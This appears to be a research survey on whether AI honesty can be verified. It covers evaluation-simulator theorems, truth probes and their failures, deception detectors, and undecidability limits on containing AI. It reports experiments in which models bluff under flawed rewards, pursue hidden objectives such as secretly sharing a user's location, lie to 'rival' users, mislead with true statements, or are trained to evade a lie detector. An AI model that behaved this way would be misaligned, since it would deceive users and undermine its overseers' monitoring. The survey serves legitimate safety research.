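By the paper's definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either one. Most of the result follows from assuming that a strategy is indifferent among all agents that do perfectly in training. The evaluation simulator is such an agent, so the strategy may produce it. The theorem's contribution is to show that such a simulator always exists if the evaluator would make a mistake anywhere outside training.

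The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. "May" would be accurate whether this happened in half of all training runs or one in a billion. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but developers can't use it to estimate the risk.

Real training methods favour some solutions over others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, which would help if honesty were simpler than simulation. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that honesty would be simpler, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter only has to translate it. But a language model has already been trained extensively to predict what people will say, so the engineer's verdict may be just as easy for it to produce. Nobody knows whether training generally favours honesty or simulation. Because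 the definition of indifference depends on what developers know, the theorem could stop applying to a strategy if developers understood these tendencies better.

Developers could also base feedback on something other than behaviour, such as readings of the model's internal activations, which the theorem doesn't cover. Or they could improve the evaluator, for example by having two models debate in front of it. This shrinks the dangerous region, but the theorem still applies if the evaluator still makes any mistakes.

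Carefully prepared training data doesn't avoid the problem by itself. An engineer who plants a subtle bug can label the code correctly, even if others would struggle to find the bug. Mason and Anand exclude data like this from their theorem about time-consuming checks, because the people preparing it can take as long as they like. Theorem 5.2 does cover such data, because it assumes perfect labels. Training on planted bugs rules out a model that simulates a careless engineer, but it may still produce one that simulates a more thorough engineer.

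Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables. This makes the problem easier than the real one, so it doesn't weaken the negative result. But it leaves out what ARC describes in its 2021 report as the core difficulty, which is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. So a way around Theorem 5.2 might not protect the diamond. Friedl and colleagues recognise that if the agent has no concept that corresponds to a diamond, even the definition of an honest answer fails.

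### From easy questions to hard ones

The theorem doesn't establish how often honesty fails to carry over, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report one encouraging result in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of them and gave a false answer in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

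They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective and told it to keep the secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip while also sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when asked directly. After the training, it nearly always admitted to having one, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the runs that had none. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. The model still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as it had before the training.

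Honesty carried over a long way in this experiment, from school questions to secret objectives. But the experiment can't distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator. The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so an evaluator who read them would mark an admission as correct. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions on which the model knows better than its evaluator, and an independent way to find the answers.

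Researchers can imitate this situation by withholding answers they know. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with two Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In their easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations) on comparisons between numbers, then used it to judge harder statements. They also tested methods that use no correct labels.

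The results depended on what else was in the text. In one test, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Adding a statement to the prompt that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen solution reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods classified statements from a fact-checking website as true or false. The easy-to-hard probe's classifications matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

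The easy-to-hard probe separated safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUC of 0.87 on the model with 70 billion weights, but only 0.67 on the one with 8 billion. The first score is good for a probe trained only on comparing numbers, but without the correct labels, a user could not have known which of the two probes to trust. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they cause serious damage.

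These failures differ from the one in Theorem 5.2 because the number comparisons contained no political statements, so training didn't reward the probe for tracking politics. Honesty can therefore fail to generalize even when nothing in training resembles an evaluation simulator.

### Learning from flawed feedback

Harris and colleagues tried to get better behaviour from feedback they knew was flawed. Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hoped the model would learn to fit its answers to the evaluator described, and so give the answers an ideal evaluator would want when the prompt describes one.

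The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on political articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its perspective. The model was then tested with the label "unbiased", which it hadn't seen in training. The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to classify a user's answer to a simple addition problem as right or wrong. Here the label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, meaning how much reward the model would get for approving a wrong answer. Both experiments compared the method with training without labels and training with labels in random order.

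| Result | Before training | No labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on political topics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums approved (apparently as a share of all answers) | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The correct labels helped in both experiments. In the political experiment, they undid less than half of the damage from training on biased articles, as scored by another AI model. In the addition experiment, the model learned to follow the labels in six of nine training runs but kept approving wrong sums in the other three, a difference that the average doesn't show.

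The addition experiment is also an easier test than it first appears. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while approving it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so the honest answer already earned more whenever s was below 1. The model therefore had plenty of examples in which a low number on the label went with rewards for honesty, and the final test used an even lower number. This shows that a model can extend a pattern from evaluators who reward honesty to stricter ones, but not that it will be honest about something none of its evaluators could judge.

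*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward with a built-in flaw and works out when it leads to dishonesty. A model must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns b points without any check, even when the program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input, and it earns r points if the program fails on that input and nothing otherwise.

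Suppose the model finds a working input for a fraction p of buggy programs when it tries. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

p × r / b > 1.

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths problems on which "I don't know" earned the unchecked reward. No run that began above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time, while runs below it usually ended in bluffing unless the model improved fast enough. Setting the reward for honesty too high also caused problems. When r was 3 times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

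These results make Theorem 5.1 a less reliable guide to real training. A perfectly capable agent would find a working input every time, so honesty would be its best policy whenever r is larger than b. On the harder logic puzzles, the model began with p = 0.66, and in one set of runs the ratio was 0.92, so r was about 1.39 times b. The best possible policy was therefore honest, but after 160 training steps the model was honest on at most 47% of the puzzles where it had an incentive to bluff. Bluffing earned more reward at the model's starting skill, and it replaced the attempts from which the model could have learned.

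The order of training mattered too. When Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers that passed a check, p rose to 0.77. With r and b unchanged, an honest attempt then earned about 7% more than a bluff, and the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

They measure honesty by whether the model gives the right verdict, so a model that had become worse at judging would also count as dishonest. On the easier logic puzzles, however, they have evidence against such a loss of ability. After the model had collapsed into bluffing, a probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still recover the right verdict from the model's activations.

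## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activations?

A model can give false answers while its activations still contain the true ones, as Bottman and Oblomkov found with a model that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles. Activations also contain far more information than token entropy, which depends only on the probabilities at the end of the computation. A verifier who can read the activations has to find, among thousands of numbers, the ones that represent what the model takes to be true, and then rule out that they represent something else that usually correlates with truth.

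### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates these lists. In later layers, the list for the last word of "The earth is round" can carry information about the whole sentence. To build a probe, researchers run many statements through the model, record this list for each one, and train a small classifier to predict from the numbers alone whether the statement is true. Most probes are linear:

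p = σ(θ · φ + b).

Here φ is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b but leaves the language model unchanged.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier, non-linear probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on statements about six topics and tested them on a seventh, with 69% to 97% accuracy. On general scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%. But when they negated some of these facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 60%, even though some of the probes had trained on the original statements. The probes had apparently learned something that matched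 truth only in sentences without a negation.

The language model may have partly caused the failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across a range of models. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only required an AUC above 0.5, meaning better than chance, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

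Second, researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, a problem that better models don't remove. Among those statements, the true ones may also be the ones that are commonly believed or found in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that detected any of these properties would have scored well on their original data. People want a probe for statements where these properties differ, but they can't label those statements.

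### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the first text a score p⁺ and the second a score p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

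[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that scores everything 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the scores is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the probe doesn't just detect the last word.

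They hoped that very few features in a model, truth among them, would be consistent in this way. A probe that minimised the loss would then be a truth probe, and it might work on questions that no person could answer.

The first results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on its activations didn't fall. However, CCS only sorts the answers into two groups. Burns and colleagues chose which group to call "true" by taking whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the answers.

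### Why consistency is not enough

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. The probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) has a loss of 0, the lowest possible. The first term of the loss is [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two scores is 0.

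Two questions are enough to see this. Cats are mammals, and 22 + 59 is not 237.

| Feature | Scores for "Are cats mammals?" (p⁺, p⁻) | Scores for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer is yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| The question contains a number | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The question ends in a question mark | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The question mentions Paris | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

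With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, and every one has a loss of zero.

A real probe's scores are never exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for probes with any scores. For any probe and any pattern of answers, another probe gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. To reverse the probe's answer to a question, we replace each score p with 1 − p. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term of the loss stays at 0.01. With the original formula, the second term would drop from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is lower for scores near 0 than for scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a flaw and use a corrected term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases.

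The theorems show that these rival probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a linear probe can produce every pattern. For instance, subtracting the averages prevents a linear probe from giving the same answer to every question, as in the last two rows of the table. Which remaining pattern training finds depends on the model, prompt and training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no reason why it should be the true one.

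Stricter consistency rules would exclude some rivals, such as "true and commonly believed", which satisfies the CCS rule. But Levinstein and Herrmann note that even checking all the laws of probability would not isolate truth. The hardest rivals to exclude are other people's beliefs. Language models learn to predict what many different people will write, so they probably represent what those people think. A person's false beliefs pass every test of consistency if they are consistent with each other. So do the answers an evaluation simulator computes, if the evaluator it simulates is consistent.

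The theorems here prove that consistency alone doesn't identify truth. They don't rule out probes trained with correct labels, which exclude every feature that disagrees with truth on a labelled statement. They also don't cover methods that change a model's activations and observe the effect on its answers.

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with a theorem that Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 about learning without labels in general. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent hidden numbers, a for brightness and b for size, which both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

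u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out a and b. A second program could therefore use u and v as its hidden numbers and draw each picture as often as the first program does. No collection of unlabelled pictures, however large, can show whether the hidden numbers are brightness and size or two mixtures of them. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent hidden quantities. As with CCS, resolving the ambiguity requires labels or further assumptions.

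### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether methods like CCS pick up rival features in practice. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at judging the reviews. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

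In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her beliefs, since a feature that tracks whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would give the same result. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about texts on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes made the same errors on new texts about companies, while the other two methods mostly gave the correct answers.

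Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that CCS was right only 50% to 57% of the time on simple sentences and their negations. Even after they subtracted the averages, most of their probes had learned to detect the word "not". In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

Later research has treated CCS as one method among several. Another method finds only the direction in which the activations vary most. It ignores consistency but usually gives similar answers, so the pairs of texts probably contributed more to CCS's results than the loss did. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) kept the pairs but changed the normalisation, because the most prominent feature left after subtracting the averages may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained with labels worked well in all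 their experiments, and much of the later work uses labels.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

The main worry about a probe trained on labeled examples is that it may not work where nobody has labels, especially when the model's answers are false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should reject 22 + 59 = 81 and accept 22 + 59 = 91. They trained eight base models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

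The probes were trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, where the model gives Bob's answer. A probe that follows the model's output would fail on these. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between a probe for Bob's answers and a probe for the truth. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the 0.53 of a probe for Bob's answers to the 0.87 of a probe for the truth in Alice's prompts.

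Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer. Methods that don't use labels recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions. Their supposed advantage is that they can be trained on all the questions, but when they were, CCS recovered only 15% and a related method only 36%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without any examples of them. They recorded the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose scores were far from the usual pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The detector did worse on tasks where the models answered much the same way for both characters, so it must have detected more than Bob's name.

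These are some of the best results for reading knowledge from activations, but the setting was favourable. Each model learned in training to give right answers for Alice and wrong ones for Bob, so the truth remained useful for its task. The experiments don't show what happens in a model whose task never calls for the correct answer.

### The secret-bit game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that when a probe trained on honest answers fails on a dishonest model, the cause may be the probe's labels. The failure therefore does not prove that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

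In Jayabahu's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by tracking a particular letter.

| User | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
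| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same examples and labels and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of a for the true bit has an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

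Jayabahu trained a model, Gemma-2-9B, with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test trial. In the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, and reversing this probe would give an AUC of 0.994. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, they scored 1.000 on new rival trials, so the activations still contained the true bit.

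The ambiguity doesn't always reverse the probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them. In Gemma, the ally-trained probe tracked the true bit in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. Mallen and colleagues' experiments had the same ambiguity, since Alice's answers were both correct and what the model would output, but their middle-layer probes usually tracked the truth.

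A probe can therefore pass every test on honest examples and still be useless on dishonest ones. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on the same Llama-3.1-8B model with the same prompt. One was trained on ally trials with that prompt and the other on ally trials with a different prompt. Both were right on every ally trial in the test, but on rival trials one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

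Jayabahu acknowledges three limits. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and no comparison used equal numbers, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. They also needed labelled examples of the model lying, which a monitor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

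To test this, Jayabahu made models infer the bit from a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. In Gemma, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. They could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the probes were reading something the model had computed. But no model in this version of the game lied reliably to rivals, so the main result remains untested for facts a model has to work out.

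### What would make a feature a belief

Even a perfect truth probe may not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions.

Harding proposed in 2023 three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. For a belief, the property is truth, and the last condition matters because honesty depends on what a model believes, even when it is mistaken. If a model holds a common misconception and a probe trained on correct labels still gives the right answer, the probe has found some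 information about the truth but not the model's belief.

High accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. To test whether a model uses a pattern, researchers can change the pattern and see whether the model's answers change. Jayabahu did this by adding multiples of the probes' directions to the activations. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction that predicted the true bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Qwen model, a larger change made 57% of the tested answers truthful. But the change was the same on every trial, so it may only have biased the model toward one answer. The experiment can't show whether either model was using the truth.

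Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) later proposed four standards for a belief-like representation. The representation should generally be right about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy), respect logic (coherence) and work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when producing output (use). The failures with negation are failures of coherence, and a truth direction that works for cities but not for animals lacks uniformity. Each standard can be met to different degrees, so whether a model has beliefs may not have a yes-or-no answer.

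Levinstein and Herrmann argue that experiments have to settle whether language models have beliefs, because tracking the truth may be a good way to predict the next token. They are responding to critics who argue that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. A model may have no belief about some statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two categories, which doesn't force every statement into "true" or "false".

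### Scoring a lie detector

Testing a lie detector requires examples already labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to help them find out.

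One difficulty is that deception can be strategic or reflexive, and a detector that works on one kind might fail on the other. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat, while a poker player who bluffs has thought about what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can look for the difference by changing what the model has reason to think its audience believes, but they have to investigate each behaviour separately.

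Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK counts the denial as dishonest, but the model may have been playing a part, like an actor speaking false lines, without trying to deceive anyone.

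Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its false statement may have been honest. Methods that learn a model's belief from one conversation and use it to label lies in another may therefore get the labels wrong.

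Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. One is to detect known falsehoods instead of deception, which avoids judging the model's intentions but still requires researchers to know its beliefs. Another is to use cases where the model writes out a plan to deceive before it answers. These labels are usually clear, but a detector could score well by recognising the written plan and then miss deception when the model doesn't write one. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. In the quirky models and the secret-bit game, researchers can score a truth probe because they know the correct answers, but those answers may differ from what the model believes.

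### Recent detectors

The scores of recent detectors vary widely. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive detected strategic deception with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In 2026, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that the average AUC of their probes outside the training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning did not optimize against the probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.374, for models instructed to deceive, and attributes about 71% of the variation between probes to the prompts used to train them. Jayabahu's game offers one possible explanation for scores below 0.5, but Jayabahu didn't test whether it applies to these studies.

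Reading a model's activations doesn't always detect lies better than asking the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not. This had an average AUC of 0.82, even for lies that the models had been trained to tell. Their best method, asking a model with extra training in honesty, reached 0.88, and the truth probes they tried on activations did not beat it.

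A truth probe can also miss deception that involves no false statement. Suppose a model runs only the easy tests on a program and reports that every test it ran passed. The report is true, but the user will probably believe that the program works. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some of the three open models tested could reliably mislead in this way.

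Developers could also destroy a probe's usefulness by training against it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, and a model that was deliberately trained to evade the method and does. The paper therefore recommends combining the reading with other checks in an audit. This example doesn't show that every detector can be evaded, or that ordinary training would produce a model that evades this one.

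## Can an algorithm decide whether a program will always behave as required?

Output text, tests and activations each give a verifier part of the evidence about a model. Suppose the verifier instead has the complete code, which fully determines what the program will do, and no time limit. Turing proved in 1936 that even this verifier can't always reach a correct verdict.

### The halting problem

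Suppose a program D solved the halting problem, meaning that it always correctly determined whether a given program stops on a given input. We could use D to build another program, G. When G receives the code of a program p, it uses D to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. If D returns "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If D returns "runs forever", G stops.

When G is given its own code, it runs forever if D returns "stops" and stops if D returns "runs forever". D is wrong either way, so a D that is always correct cannot exist.

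Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. More generally, a property is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program that has it and never confirms one that lacks it. The procedure may run forever when the property is absent. Stopping is therefore confirmable, but running forever is not. If it were, we could run the two procedures side by side until one gave a result, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

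### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which covers almost everything people want to know about programs. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. A property concerns behaviour if any two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. The length of a program's code is not a property of its behaviour, and an algorithm can easily measure it.

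An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a computer controls a safe, and its programs are required never to open it. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs the computation, without any outside effect, and then opens the safe. This program opens the safe if and only if the computation halts. An algorithm that could tell which programs open the safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

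The same construction works for any property that meets the two conditions. A program that does nothing forever either has the property or lacks it. We can choose a second program of the opposite kind and write a third that works on the puzzle first, then behaves like the second. Whether the third program has the property depends on whether the puzzle stops.

One famous puzzle of this kind is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an exception. The program will never open the safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody knows whether it is, although mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

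### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this construction to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They define a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R will harm people when given input D, which may describe the state of the whole world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run only if Harm classifies it as harmless. They also define a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then executes an instruction that harms people. This program is harmful exactly when the computation stops, so no algorithm can compute Harm for every program.

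"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any computer program and that its programming language includes a harmful instruction. The paper concludes that containment is incomputable.

The conclusion holds for a method that must handle every possible program, but it does not rule out proving that a particular superintelligence is harmless. A machine that can simulate every program can still be provably harmless if it runs the simulations only internally and never executes the harmful instruction itself.

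Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment much more strictly than usual. The control strategy must block the AI when there is reason to predict harm and must let it act otherwise. An AI locked in a box where it can never act is therefore not contained in their sense, because the box also blocks harmless actions. In verification terms, the box is sound but not complete. They discuss complete isolation and object that it would give up the benefits of having the AI.

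Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is impossible in principle. In the published version, they limit this claim to "total containment" and add that approximate methods may work, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero.

### What certificates can establish

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out how much a verifier can still do. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other forbidden ones. Every entry needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For example, the certificate that a program opens the safe can be the number of steps it takes to do so, which the gatekeeper can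 check by running the program for that long. Such a rulebook can cover a category of programs if and only if membership in the category is confirmable.

He considers three requirements. Safety here means that a program never opens the safe. Confidentiality means that it publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Responsiveness means that it eventually answers every request. For each requirement, the table shows whether certificates can cover all the programs that comply, and whether they can cover all those that don't.

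| Category | Confirmable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the safe | Yes | Run the program until it does |
| Never opens the safe | No | A program can work on a puzzle and then open the safe |
| Keeps the secret | No | A program can work on a puzzle and then publish the secret |
| Leaks the secret | No | A program can publish 0 at once if the secret is 0, but work on a puzzle first if the secret is 1 |
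| Answers every request | No | On request number n, a program can work on a puzzle for n steps, then answer only if the puzzle hasn't stopped |
| Leaves some request unanswered | No | A program can work on a puzzle before answering anything |

In each "No" row, the program belongs to the category exactly when the puzzle runs forever. If every program in the category had a certificate, we could therefore confirm every case in which a computation never stops, and no procedure can do that.

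A gatekeeper could catch a program that published 0 for one secret and 1 for the other, but the program in the fourth row of the table leaks by staying silent. If the secret is 1 and no report has appeared, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the puzzle will run forever or is only slow. This result assumes that readers of the report see what the program publishes and in what order, but not when. Other assumptions about what they see could change the result.

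Pérez-Acle also proves that, roughly, a requirement about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a finite record of events can establish that a program meets it, whatever the program does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" satisfies this condition, but "never states a falsehood" does not, because the next statement could always be false.

Any sound set of certificates also leaves out some harmless program only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound set can't include such a certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the program does no harm. This argument proves that the program is harmless, provided the certificates are sound, so we could add the program to the permitted list. But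 the longer list would leave out another program built in the same way.

Most gatekeepers don't need a complete list. Let P be all the permitted programs, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It is enough to find a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations and always reach a verdict exactly when some such A is decidable. For example, O might contain only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these from their text, and all of them satisfy the three requirements.

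The Linux operating system uses this approach for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. Its verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. A crude rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five internal states in a simple model. The rule "admit only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere" never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five.

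### What a time limit changes

If the computer shuts down every program after T steps, the gatekeeper can decide whether a given program will open the safe by running it for T steps in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system). The other two requirements also become decidable if they apply only to the first T steps and, for responsiveness, to a fixed number of requests.

Pérez-Acle proves that no faster checker that only reads the code is always right. The proof uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "permitted", it opens the safe, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it stops. Either verdict is therefore wrong if the program still has a few steps left when the checker finishes. The checker can be right only by taking so long that the program runs out of time before it can act.

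Running the checker inside another program may slow it down, so the exact theorem is that an always-correct checker must take at least some fixed fraction of T steps on such a program. The program stays short because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

In a small demonstration, Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was always right, while the other seven, including one that simulated half the limit, were always wrong.

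A method that is always faster than running the program must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict, though not necessarily often. An attacker has to know the checker's code to write the contrary program, so keeping the code secret would make an attack harder, but the contrary program would still exist.

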